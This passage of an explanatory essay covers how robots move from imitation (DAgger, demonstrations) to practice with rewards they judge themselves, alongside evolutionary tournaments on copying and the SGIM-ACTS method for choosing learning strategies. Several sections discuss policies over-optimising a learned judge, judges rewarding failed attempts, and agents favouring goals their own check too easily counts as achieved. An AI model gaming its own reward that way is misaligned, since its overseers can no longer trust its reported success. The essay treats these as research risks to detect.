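The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The formula comes from starting with a run in which the expert controls every step, then handing the steps over to the learner one at a time from the beginning. Each handover changes the cost only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step. They disagree with an average probability of ε, and each disagreement adds at most u, so after T handovers the extra cost is at most uTε. With u at 2, the limit on the extra cost in the 200-step task above is 0.4 instead of 20. If DAgger runs for enough rounds, it finds a policy that meets this guarantee, apart from a constant that does not grow with the length of the task.

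The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If the arm pulls the drawer off its runners, even the expert cannot finish the job. A single error may then add loss at every remaining step, so u grows with T and the bound is quadratic again.

In the kart game, each round of DAgger added one lap of training data, about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Ross and colleagues also tested the method on Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the image. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings had no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it. When DAgger's player reached that position, the planner supplied the action to take, and the player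 learned to get free. DAgger's player covered about 2,980 units per stage on average, where a typical stage was 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

On a physical robot, DAgger loses some of the safety that made copying attractive, because the learner has to make mistakes before the expert can correct them. The expert can stay in control for part of each early round, which reduces the mistakes but does not eliminate them. (The learner questions the expert here to collect training data, rather than to stay safe as it might with a mentor.) People also find it hard to specify the right joint movements for a recorded image, so robot operators usually watch the policy run and take the controls when it goes wrong.

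### From copying to practice

An agent that copies perfectly still performs no better than its demonstrator, who may be slow or clumsy at the controls. Many systems therefore use demonstrations as a starting point for reinforcement learning, in one or more of the following ways.

Some methods keep the demonstrations in the agent's replay memory, the stored past experience it trains on repeatedly. If half of every training batch comes from successful demonstrations, a robot arm can begin to learn which states lead to success before it has opened the drawer itself.

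Others add a penalty for departing from the copied behaviour. The agent then looks for the action with the lowest value of:

L = −Q(s, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

Q is the critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The copied policy's suggestion is ã, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5 for the suggested pull and 0.6 for a sharper one, and the squared distance between them is 0.04. With β at 1, the arm makes the sharper pull, because its score of −0.56 is lower than the suggestion's −0.5. With β at 5, the sharper pull scores −0.4, so the arm keeps to the suggestion.

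The most common arrangement is to train a policy on demonstrations and then let it improve by trial and error, as *SimpleVLA-RL* did in simulation. Recent experiments on physical robots give some evidence of how much the policy improves after the copying stops.

### What current robots learn by trial

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model using demonstrations, corrections and practice. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of each target task, including folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The robots then attempted the tasks themselves. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure and, for some tasks, took over to correct mistakes.

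Practice changed the policy through a second network that predicts how many steps remain until success. If this network predicts 400 steps now and 320 after the next 50, the robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50, which is better than expected. During training, actions that do better than expected are labelled positive and those that do worse are labelled negative, and the policy learns from both. When the robot is deployed, its instructions include the positive label, which steers it towards the better actions. Human corrections are always labelled positive.

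On the espresso task and on one of the hardest laundry items, a button-up shirt, practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures roughly in half, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. Practice also helped without human corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 uncorrected attempts raised successes per hour by about 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, and the model often failed after demonstrations alone. After two rounds of 600 uncorrected attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

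Amin and colleagues found that corrections mostly fixed large mistakes. An operator who takes over disrupts the task, and even skilled operators cannot correct consistently or improve subtler qualities such as speed. DAgger's guarantee assumes a better teacher than these operators. The robots also still needed people to judge success and reset the scene.

The company's engineers updated the policy between batches of attempts, not while the robot was moving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this lets engineers test each new version independently before the robot collects more data.

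Improvement by trial can also need much less human involvement. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, trained a model on 200 remote-controlled demonstrations of picking up a cube and inserting a peg. They then froze the model and trained a small network to correct its movements, using a schedule to adjust the maximum size of the corrections during training. Half of each training batch came from stored successful attempts by the frozen model, not from the human recordings. Within two hours and without human intervention, the model and network together succeeded at both tasks in every trial.

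Xiao and colleagues next used this improved policy as a teacher. The original model began each attempt, and the improved one took over after a random number of steps and completed the task. This produced demonstrations of how to recover from the original model's mistakes. DAgger uses the same idea, but with a human expert in place of the trained policy.

After retraining on 200 such demonstrations, the original model picked up the cube in all 30 trials. A version trained on human demonstrations succeeded in only 10 of 30. It tended to push the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck, a situation that no human recording contained. Both versions succeeded every time at peg insertion. In simulation, however, human demonstrations better prepared the model for long tasks that combined skills it had learned separately.

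The newest of these experiments, *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), also from Physical Intelligence, focused on the few seconds of a task that need the most precision. Xu and colleagues collected one to ten hours of demonstrations for each of four tasks: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a charger and plugging in an Ethernet cable. A policy trained to copy the demonstrations handled the easy parts. For the hard part, they compressed the large model's internal features into one short list of numbers, the "RL token", and trained a small network to adjust the large model's suggested movements. During training, they sometimes hid the suggestion from the small network, which might otherwise have just repeated it. The penalty formula above comes from this paper.

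The small network practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Its success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. On the charger and Ethernet tasks, where the copied policy was already reliable, the robot completed the hard part about three times faster. Half of the trained policy's attempts at inserting the Ethernet cable were faster than every human demonstration. The robot also learned to press the connector against the port and wiggle it slightly, which nobody had shown it.

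Xu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on the Ethernet task. Performance fell most when they removed the penalty for departing from the copied policy, which is fairly direct evidence that copying should constrain exploration on precise tasks. A version of DAgger succeeded about as often as the full method but was limited by the speed of its human teachers. Xiao and colleagues' method failed to learn the task. It chose a new correction every fiftieth of a second, so hundreds of decisions could separate an action from its reward. Xu and colleagues' network chose ten steps at a time, so a phase of 250 to 1,000 steps required only 25 to 100 decisions.

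This evidence supports starting with copying and then moving on to practice, since practice produced the largest gains and some new behaviour. These experiments did not test a robot that first explored out of curiosity, so they do not show that copying is the better start. Amin and colleagues describe their system's exploration as naive, because it relies on randomness in the policy and on people's interventions to find new solutions.

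These experiments also leave the safety argument mostly untested. Their main results concern success and speed, so they give little indication of how much danger copying avoids. *Physical AI* recommends that evaluations report the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents.

### The tournament of copiers

A different argument for copying comes from evolution. Animals that learn from others avoid the effort and risk of finding everything out for themselves, but they may pick up wrong or outdated information. For *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) ran a computer tournament to find out how much copying helps. They offered a first prize of €10,000 and received 104 strategies, mostly from academics.

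Each simulated agent could learn up to 100 behaviours with different payoffs. Most payoffs were small and a few were large, and any of them could change from one round to the next. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

- Innovate taught it a random new behaviour and that behaviour's exact payoff.
- Observe showed it a behaviour that another agent was performing, with some risk of error about the behaviour or its payoff.
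- Exploit performed a behaviour it already knew, and this was the only way to earn anything.

An agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round. Agents with higher average lifetime earnings were more likely to produce the offspring that replaced it, and the offspring usually inherited its parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a 10,000-round simulation. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed together under a range of conditions.

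Most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of innovating and observing would win. The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. In the first stage, the share of learning moves that a strategy spent on Observe was one of the two strongest predictors of its score. Successful strategies also spent little time learning and tended to learn when payoffs had just fallen.

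Observing and innovating each took one round. Observing was worthwhile because other agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, and so unintentionally filtered the information for observers. Under the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the best of five random behaviours is worth about 2.3 times the average. An agent that copies another that knows five such behaviours can therefore expect to learn one worth that much, rather than the average one it could expect from innovating. Copying errors also introduced some new behaviours, because an observer could learn a different behaviour from the one it had watched.

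A person who demonstrates a task to a robot filters information in the same way, by leaving out the methods that did not work. But in the tournament a behaviour was worth the same to every agent, whereas a grip that works well for a human hand may be useless to a gripper with two fingers.

### Rogers' paradox

Copiers depend on someone else having explored. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers built a simple model of this dependence. *Chapter 8 Rogers’ Paradox*, from an online book, introduces the model with the example of unfamiliar foods. A person can taste each one and risk being poisoned, or eat what a healthy-looking neighbour eats. A population with copiers seems obviously better off.

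In Rogers' model, copying does not raise a population's average payoff. Suppose that knowing the right food adds 10 to an agent's payoff and tasting to find it subtracts 3, so a taster ends up with 7. The first copier gets nearly 10, because almost everyone around is a taster with current knowledge. As copiers multiply, more of them copy other copiers, and when the environment changes, outdated choices keep circulating. The copiers' average payoff falls until it reaches 7, at which point copying has no advantage and stops spreading. Everyone then averages 7, the same as if nobody copied. *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds the model, explains that this contradicts the common claim that social learning makes a population better adapted on average.

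The tournament does not refute this result, because its scores measured how well a strategy spread in competition with others, and a strategy can take over a population without making the population better off.

One reply is that Rogers' model gave copying too few benefits. According to *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that there is no paradox if the only benefit of copying is to avoid the effort of learning. In their own models, copying also made individual learning easier and more accurate, and it could then benefit the population. The robots described above are more like the copiers in those models than like Rogers' copiers, because demonstrations made their later practice more productive.

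A more specific reply is that an agent should copy selectively. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed a learner that copies first and explores for itself only if the copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. In their model, this learner always does better than a pure copier and typically better than a pure explorer. People seem to be selective too. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* counts at least 26 documented strategies, such as copying the majority or copying successful people, and argues that ordinary learning from reward can explain an important part of them.

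Selectivity may matter less when many people have improved a behaviour. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a later tournament that extended the original one to model culture that accumulates over time. According to the paper's subtitle, complex products of collective improvement favour "blind copying". This may be because a newcomer cannot tell which details of such a product are essential.

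A robot that copies and then practises where the copy fails is close to Enquist and colleagues' critical learner, provided it has some way to detect the failure. In their model, this strategy could lose its advantage if copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very quickly, or copying takes far more resources than exploring. The last condition could apply to a robot that needs hours of an operator's time for a skill it could have learned by practising overnight.

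## The view that the agent should judge its own success

A robot that practises has to find out which of its attempts worked. In Amin and colleagues' experiments with laundry and espresso, people labelled every attempt. If four robot arms each took 48 seconds per attempt at a drawer task, they would make 300 attempts an hour, and someone would have to watch them all. Researchers who want the agent to judge its own success would have a model assess the attempts instead. One person could then look after several robots, mainly to pick up dropped objects.

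Judging may also be easier than acting. An arm may need a hundred well-aimed movements to open the middle drawer, and one bad movement can make the gripper miss the handle. A model may need only one clear image to tell whether the drawer is open. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) compares this with learning to stack objects, where a learner may see that a stack has collapsed before learning to build one reliably.

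The argument works best when the result is visible. A camera can show that a drawer is open, but it may not show how tightly a robot has driven a screw. Schaffer and colleagues would add other measurements when success depends on force or on how deep a part sits in its slot.

### Success detectors

The simplest form of self-reward comes from a success detector, a model that classifies the result of an attempt as 1 for success or 0 for failure. The robot can use this output as its reward and as a signal to stop, so it doesn't keep pulling a drawer that is already open.

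A detector that rejects successes mostly slows learning, but one that accepts failures teaches the robot to repeat them. Schaffer and colleagues aim for a detector that accepts at least 90% of successes and at most 2% of failures. If an arm opens the drawer in half of its attempts, a detector that just met these targets would reward about 45 successes and 1 failure in every 100 attempts. But if the arm succeeds only 1% of the time, the same detector would reward about 9 successes and 20 failures in every 1,000 attempts, so most of the rewards would be wrong.

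An accurate detector can therefore still be a poor source of reward for training a beginner. This is a good reason for an agent to copy first and score itself afterwards, and most of the experiments below start from a policy trained on demonstrations. Copying first isn't strictly necessary, though. Schroeder and colleagues' robots learned some tasks starting from random policies, using a reward model that scored progress instead of only success.

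### Scoring progress from video

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, can estimate how far a robot got from a video of its attempt and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out". *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) first tested in simulation whether such a progress score is more useful than a verdict of success or failure. The team trained a vision-language model to predict either success or progress, then used its predictions as rewards on three manipulation tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress learned nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, while those trained on predicted success did much worse.

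Lee and colleagues therefore chose a scale from 1 to 5 for rating the state at the end of an attempt. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed, a 3 means the robot made good progress but missed a major requirement, and a 5 means the result meets every requirement.

Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, which is a problem for anyone training a judge. A model that saw only successes could learn to give every video a 5. Lee and colleagues made failures out of the successes in two ways:

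- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure at cleaning the pot, and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf.
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot seemed to stop before finishing.

The training data also included real attempts, some of them failures, that people had already scored, for a total of about 45,000 examples. Without the artificial failures, the average error of the smaller of the two models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

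Lee and colleagues had a person review each example in a separate test set, and kept 2,831 examples whose scores the reviewers confirmed. Their larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models they compared. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics, had an error of 0.91.

They then used both models as rewards on a real WidowX arm. The arm started with a policy trained on demonstrations of other tasks and practised two new ones for 6,000 steps each. The table shows the number of successes in 20 test trials after practice with each kind of reward.

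| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 | 9 |
| RoboReward | 10 | 16 |
| A person | 15 | 18 |

The rise from 2 to 16 on the drawer is far too large to be chance, and the comparison with a person's rewards is useful because everything else about the training was the same. The gap between 16 and 18 is too small to show that the person was a better judge. In describing the experiment, Lee and colleagues do not say who judged the test trials, or whether that person knew which reward had trained each policy.

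### Progress labels from the clock

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 11 evenly spaced frames from each demonstration video and used each frame's position in time as its progress label, so a frame 30% of the way through was labelled 0.3. This avoided scoring the videos by hand or with another model. They used videos from 24 sources, including robots, people's hands and simulators, to train three versions of a vision-language model. One estimates progress from 0 to 1, another decides whether the task is complete, and the third compares two frames and picks the one closer to the goal.

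Time is only a rough guide to progress. If a demonstrator spends the first third of a video lining up the gripper, the labels rise to about 0.3 before the drawer has moved. The progress model matched the label exactly only 14% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing among the 11 values, and came within 0.2 of it about half the time. A learner can still use such scores if they usually rise when the robot does something useful. In simulation, where Wu and colleagues could compare the scores with the simulator's record, the progress model correctly ordered about 80% of the pairs of states it compared.

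The gains in simulation were small. On ManiSkill3 benchmark tasks that the reward model had not seen in training, practice raised the success rate from 55.6% to 58.9% with the progress score, and to 60.7% with the simulator's true reward. Each result after practice comes from a single training run, and the rates varied by about two or three points between evaluations of the same policy, so the 3.3-point gain is weak evidence that practice with the progress score helped. Practice with the sum of the three kinds of score gave 55.3%, no better than the policy before practice. Practice with RoboReward's larger model gave 53.4%, perhaps because Lee and colleagues had trained it to score finished attempts, whereas here it scored the robot every ten steps.

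On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress score to choose which of the robots' own attempts to imitate, not as a reward for further practice. They collected 60 attempts at each of four tasks, on two kinds of robot, and scored them afterwards. For a new round of behaviour cloning, they repeated the high-scoring attempts in the training data, cut other promising ones off shortly after their best moment, and dropped the rest.

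After this, successes on a drawer task rose from 28 to 37 out of 60. The robots also put a toy giraffe in a bowl 34 times instead of 23, stacked a can on a cube 33 times instead of 26, and pulled a tissue from its box 53 times instead of 5. The drawer gain alone could be chance, but gains on all four tasks are more convincing.

When the same procedure used the original vision-language model, before Wu and colleagues trained it to score progress, drawer successes fell from 28 to 11. A poor judge can therefore make a robot perform worse than it would with no judge. Successes were counted separately from the progress scores, but Wu and colleagues do not say who counted them.

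### Predicted steps to go

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used a prediction of the remaining steps, much like the one in Amin and colleagues' system, as both the reward and the success detector. Their method works in stages:

1. A pretrained vision-language model learns from demonstrations to choose the next action and to predict how many steps remain before the goal.
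2. The engineers freeze one copy of this model, which serves as the judge. Another copy controls the robot.
3. The robot attempts a task until the judge predicts that almost no steps remain, time runs out or a person stops it.
4. The judge's predictions give a reward for every step. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, and the robot tries again.

The reward for a step is the predicted number of steps left before the action, minus the predicted number left after it:

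r = d(o, g) − d(o′, g)

Here o and o′ are what the robot observes before and after the action, g is the goal, and d is the average number of remaining steps that the judge predicts. The table applies the formula to an attempt at the middle drawer, using invented numbers. Each row covers several steps to keep the table short.

| What happens | Steps left before | Steps left after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
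| The gripper reaches the handle | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| The gripper closes on the handle | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| The handle slips out | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| The gripper closes on it again | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| The drawer slides open | 30 | 2 | 28 |

The rewards add up to 58, the first prediction minus the last. The rewards for losing the handle and gripping it again cancel out, so the arm cannot raise its total by repeating these steps if there is no discounting.

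With discounting, the formula also gives the arm a reason to hurry. Ghasemipour and colleagues show this by splitting the reward into two parts:

r = −(1 − γ)·d(o′, g) + [ d(o, g) − γ·d(o′, g) ]

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that cannot change which policies are best. The rest is a penalty proportional to the number of steps left. Ghasemipour and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so the arm loses 3 points on a step that leaves it 30 steps from the goal and 0.2 on a step that leaves it 2 steps away. The best policy therefore moves quickly to states from which the demonstrators would soon have finished.

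The agent can become more efficient than its demonstrators. In a simple navigation example, Ghasemipour and colleagues created demonstrations in which a point visited five unnecessary places before going to its target. The copied policy made similar detours, but after practice with the steps-to-go reward, the point took a nearly direct route. The judge's accuracy still depends on what the demonstrations cover. If no demonstrator opened the drawer by hooking a finger behind its edge, the judge's predictions for that method may be wrong.

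### Practice without labels

Ghasemipour and colleagues tried the method on real robot arms that push coloured blocks around a table in response to instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". In each of three runs, one person looked after three or four robots for about 20 hours. The person put back fallen blocks and reshuffled the table every few minutes, but gave the model no labels or signs of success. The success rate rose from about 63% to about 87%, although the number of practice attempts was only about 3% of the number of demonstrations in the full set for this kind of task. Copying four times as many demonstrations left the success rate at about 62%, according to the project page for *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025).

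Next they replaced the blocks with a plastic banana. The robot data contained no bananas, so the judge had to rely on what the underlying model had learned from images and text on the web. Two robots practised for about eight hours, and their success rate rose from about 63% to 85%. A banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre, and the robots learned to push it at the middle or the tips.

These are among the strongest reported results for practice without labels on real robots, but it is unclear how independent they are of the reward. In simulation, a program can check whether a block has reached its target, but Ghasemipour and colleagues describe no separate check of the real robots' success rates. If those rates came from the judge, some of the rise could reflect attempts that it wrongly counted as successes. The change in how the robots pushed the banana is better evidence of real learning,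 because anyone can see it in the videos.

In one simulated experiment, Ghasemipour and colleagues supplemented the agent's self-reward with a small reward from the simulator. Two arms had to push a peg all the way into a socket, and the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end, so the simulator gave the extra reward when it had. Practice improved the policy here too. Training with 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice attempts gave better results than training with 10,000 demonstrations.

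Ghasemipour and colleagues saw success rates peak and then fall as training continued, and they suggest that the policy was then optimising the reward too hard. Luo and colleagues study this kind of failure in detail in their *CriticHack* experiments.

### Rewards from the robot's own perception

Schaffer and colleagues propose a judge that needs no separate reward model. A vision-language-action model already contains a visual encoder, the part that turns a camera image into a list of numbers, and its demonstrations already contain images of finished tasks. Their method would combine the two:

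1. The frozen encoder turns the last image of every successful demonstration into a list of numbers. For the drawer task, these lists describe various views of an open middle drawer.
2. When the robot finishes an attempt, the encoder does the same with the new image.
3. A program finds the k stored lists that are closest to the new one, and averages their squared distances from it. This average is D.
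4. The reward is a score that falls as the distance grows:

score = exp(−D/τ)

The constant τ determines how strict the score is. With τ at 0.1, a distance of 0.02 gives a score of 0.82 and a distance of 0.3 gives 0.05. Schaffer and colleagues also consider taking the lowest score over several consecutive images, so that a toy dangling briefly over a box would not count as being in it.

The robot would get this reward only at the end of an attempt, because the camera images do not steadily become more like the final one, even when the task is going well. For instance, an arm reaching for the drawer may block the camera's view of it. Schaffer and colleagues call the reward intrinsic because the robot's own perception produces it, but it is self-reward, since it measures success at the task.

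They have not yet trained a policy with this reward. Their industrial arm, a COMAU Racer 3, learned from 245 demonstrations to put a small green cube in a container. It succeeded in 28 of 50 trials, the baseline that practice would have to beat. The most common failure, in 8 of the 22 unsuccessful trials, was not centring the gripper over the cube.

Of the four projects, this one has the clearest plan for an independent check. People would label videos of the attempts without knowing the method or the score, and their labels would not be used in training. Schaffer and colleagues would also train the same learner with rewards from a person, which would show how much of any gain depends on the source of the reward.

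### Agents that set their own goals

A robot that can judge success could also practise tasks that nobody has assigned. Cédric Colas, Olivier Sigaud, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others study such agents and call them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". In a 2022 survey of the field, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a representation of what the agent is trying to achieve, paired with a function that measures whether it has succeeded. An autotelic agent repeatedly picks or invents a goal, tries to reach it and uses this function to reward itself.

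An autotelic arm might set itself the goal of opening the top drawer halfway and keep trying until, by its own check, it has succeeded. Many such agents also learn from attempts that missed their goal. If the arm tries to open the middle drawer and opens the top one instead, it can still use the attempt as an example of opening the top drawer. Lee and colleagues use the same idea in reverse when they change the instructions.

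Early agents of this kind chose goals from a list or a range of positions that their designers had supplied. In IMAGINE, a 2020 system by Colas and colleagues, a simulated partner described in simple sentences what the agent had just done, and the agent learned a function that checks whether a sentence is true of a scene. The agent could then recombine words into goals it had never heard and use the function to reward itself for reaching them.

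That last step depends on the function being accurate for unfamiliar sentences. An agent that checks its own success at goals it invented may also come to favour goals that its check too easily counts as achieved. Other people may not notice this if none of them set the goal.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tried something similar on real robots. They trained a model to propose instructions based on the current view of the table, then gradually replaced the block-pushing instructions with the model's proposals. They saw improvement on all the tasks but left the results out of their main findings because some operators had set up the robots incorrectly during part of the training.

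### When judge and actor make the same mistake

The most serious objection to these methods is that a judge may fail just when the robot needs it. Suppose the arm opens the upper drawer by mistake in 20 of 100 attempts because its visual features hardly distinguish the two drawers. A judge that accepts 2% of failures, and whose errors are unrelated to the robot's, would probably reward at most one of these mistakes. A judge that uses the same features as the robot might reward all 20, and practice would then make the mistake more common.

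Schaffer and colleagues' method is especially vulnerable to this objection because the policy and the judge would share an encoder. Their main reply is that recognising success and producing it are different abilities, so an encoder may contain the information needed to judge an attempt before the policy can use it to act well. This may apply to the arm that failed to centre its gripper, because it should be easy to see afterwards that the cube is not in the container. The reply does not apply when the error is in perception, as in the example of the two drawers. Schaffer and colleagues therefore plan to test the score on near misses, such as the wrong object in the container or the right one held just above it, and to add camera views where one is not enough.

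Ghasemipour and colleagues have some evidence that a judge can detect mistakes made by a policy from the same model. In one attempt at the peg task, the socket began to slip out of the left gripper. The slip was barely visible, and only on one camera, but the judge's prediction immediately changed from a quick finish to a wide range of possible delays. They selected this example, so it shows that such a judge can detect a mistake, but not how often it does.

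Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested how much the judge's pretraining mattered by changing only the judge and keeping the starting policy the same. One judge came from a model pretrained on images and language together, another from a model pretrained on them separately, and a third had no pretraining. The jointly pretrained judge gave the best results at every amount of demonstration data. With 20% of the data, it led to better policies than the separately pretrained judge did with 80%. Broad pretraining may thus help a judge misjudge fewer situations, although all three learned to predict the remaining steps from the same demonstrations. They accept that failures outside the demonstrations remain a problem. They suggest training the judge on labelled robot attempts and using a larger model for it, since it doesn't have to respond as quickly as the policy controlling a moving robot.

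Using a separate model as the judge removes the shared features but not the blind spots. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the WidowX gripper missed the handle and slumped to one side, and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the attempt 5 out of 5. When they prompted the model to describe the video, its description had the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. They think it described how such a task usually goes instead of what happened. It also scored an attempt that did open the drawer 2 out of 5. The arm still got better at opening the drawer after practice with this judge, which shows that a judge with obvious faults can be useful.

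Ghasemipour and colleagues kept their judge frozen during practice, and Schaffer and colleagues plan to do the same. A frozen judge cannot pick up new mistakes from the policy it is scoring, as might happen in systems that keep retraining on their own judgements, but it also cannot correct the mistakes it started with. Schaffer and colleagues would look for those mistakes by plotting the robot's own score during training alongside its success rate as judged by people. If the robot's score climbs while the success rate stays flat, the judge is probably rewarding failures.

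## The view that the agent should choose by measured benefit

A robot that can measure how well an attempt went can also use the measurement to decide how to learn next. If copying has stopped improving its grip on a drawer handle, the robot can explore instead, and if exploring leads nowhere, it can ask for another demonstration. Researchers who favour this approach argue that no source of learning is best for every task or every stage of a task, so designers who fix the order in advance will sometimes get it wrong.

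*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared video-game agents trained with and without the curiosity bonus from Random Network Distillation. The bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but lowered scores in James Bond. Across 61 Atari games, an agent with the bonus had only about an even chance of outscoring one without it, so a designer facing a new game would have had little idea which to use.

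### The strategic student

In 2012 Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer compared the problem to that of a student preparing for several exams. The student has limited time, wants the highest average mark, and must decide how many hours to give each subject and which study method to use. A robot arm faces a similar choice if it must learn to open drawers, hang mugs and stack cubes, and can either practise each task alone or copy a person.

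One simple rule for a student is to spend each hour on the subject where it will add the most marks. Suppose successive hours of history would add 10, 6, 3 and 1 marks, and successive hours of physics 8, 7, 5 and 4. A student with four hours would spend two on each subject and gain 31 marks, the highest possible total. The rule works here because each extra hour on a subject adds less than the one before.

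Choosing by measured benefit fails when progress comes late. Suppose a student has four hours to divide between history and physics, and the first two hours of physics would add nothing but the next two would add 20 marks each. The rule would put all four hours into history for 20 marks, and the student would miss the 40 available in physics. Progress often comes late when an agent explores for a rare reward. A robot arm may pull at a cabinet in a hundred different ways with no measurable improvement before one of them opens the drawer, and an agent that goes by recent progress might have given up by then.

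Lopes and Oudeyer worked out the best time to move from easier subjects to harder ones. For more general cases, they proposed a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and estimates those payoffs from the results. Duminy, Nguyen and Duhaut (2016), in *Strategic and interactive learning of a hierarchical set of tasks*, point out that this work covered only a toy example with a small, fixed set of states, outcomes and strategies.

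A similar method has helped human pupils. *Improved Performances and Motivation* (2024) describes ZPDES, a tutoring program that uses a bandit algorithm to find the exercises on which each pupil is making the most progress. In earlier field studies, pupils with different profiles learned more with it than with a sequence of exercises designed by an expert. These results support using progress to choose what to practise, but not necessarily to choose between exploring and copying.

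### How SGIM-ACTS chooses

*Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018) describes SGIM-ACTS, a system that lets a simulated robot choose what to learn, whether to explore or copy, and which teacher to ask. SGIM stands for "Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation", because the robot uses its own learning progress to decide when to learn from others.

The agent learns to produce outcomes, which are results that a few numbers can describe, such as how far a drawer is open. It divides the possible outcomes into regions. For the middle drawer, one region might contain openings of less than five centimetres and another all the wider ones. Learning then proceeds in episodes:

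1. The agent chooses a region and a strategy together. The strategies are exploring alone, mimicking a particular teacher and emulating a particular teacher.
2. If it explores, it picks a goal in the region and tries various movements to reach it. If it emulates, it does the same with a demonstrated result as its goal. If it mimics, it repeats the teacher's movement with small random variations.
3. It measures how close it can get to the goal before and after the episode. The improvement, adjusted for the number of movements it tried and the size of the outcome space, is its progress.
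4. It adds this progress to its record for that region and strategy.
5. Once the record for a region grows past a set limit, the agent splits the region in two. It compares several random splits and picks the one that best separates areas of high and low interest.

The interest of a strategy in a region depends on recent progress and on a cost:

interest = (mean recent progress) / (cost of the strategy)

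The cost can represent time, energy or a teacher's reluctance to help. The agent then chooses each combination of region and strategy with a probability of:

P = (interest − lowest interest) / (sum of the same difference over all the options)

### A worked choice

Suppose an arm is working on a single region, the wide drawer openings, and has one teacher. The progress figures in the table are invented, but the costs are those Nguyen and Oudeyer used.

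| Strategy | Mean recent progress | Cost | Interest | Interest minus lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 25% |
| Emulate | 0.10 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 75% |
| Mimic | 0.01 | 2 | 0.005 | 0 | 0% |

After a while the arm can reproduce most of the results the teacher shows it, and emulation yields less. If progress from the other two strategies stays the same, the probabilities change as follows:

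| Progress from emulation | Explore | Emulate | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The arm switches from copying to exploring without anyone scheduling the change. It returns to mimicry in the last row because emulation has become the least useful option.

Nguyen and Oudeyer's agent followed these probabilities in 95% of episodes and chose at random in the rest, so it had some chance of discovering that a neglected strategy had become useful. In about a quarter of all episodes, the agent set its goal near the outcome it was worst at reaching within the chosen region.

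Subtracting the lowest interest can exaggerate small differences. Interests of 0.050, 0.049 and 0.048 would give probabilities of 67%, 33% and 0%, although the three strategies are almost equally good. An error of 0.002 in measuring progress could reverse the order. The effect is weaker in the full system, because the agent chooses among many combinations of region and strategy.

The designers also influence the agent's choice by setting the costs. If they set the cost of copying at 4 instead of 2, the probability of exploring in the first table would rise from 25% to 44%. Nguyen and Oudeyer chose their costs arbitrarily. For a household robot, the cost of copying would partly reflect how much the owner minds being interrupted, which the robot cannot work out from its own progress.

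Another difficulty is that the agent credits progress to whichever strategy it is using at the time. Nguyen and Oudeyer describe mimicry as a way to build a repertoire of movements that emulation and exploration can later use. Some of the benefit of mimicry will therefore appear as progress during exploration, so the agent may undervalue demonstrations.

### Throwing and placing a ball

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested SGIM-ACTS on a simulated arm with one joint and a ball at its tip. The arm had to learn to throw the ball to different distances and heights, and to place it at different angles. For each movement, the agent chose 14 numbers: seven accelerations and seven durations. Placing was harder because the arm had to almost stop at the right angle.

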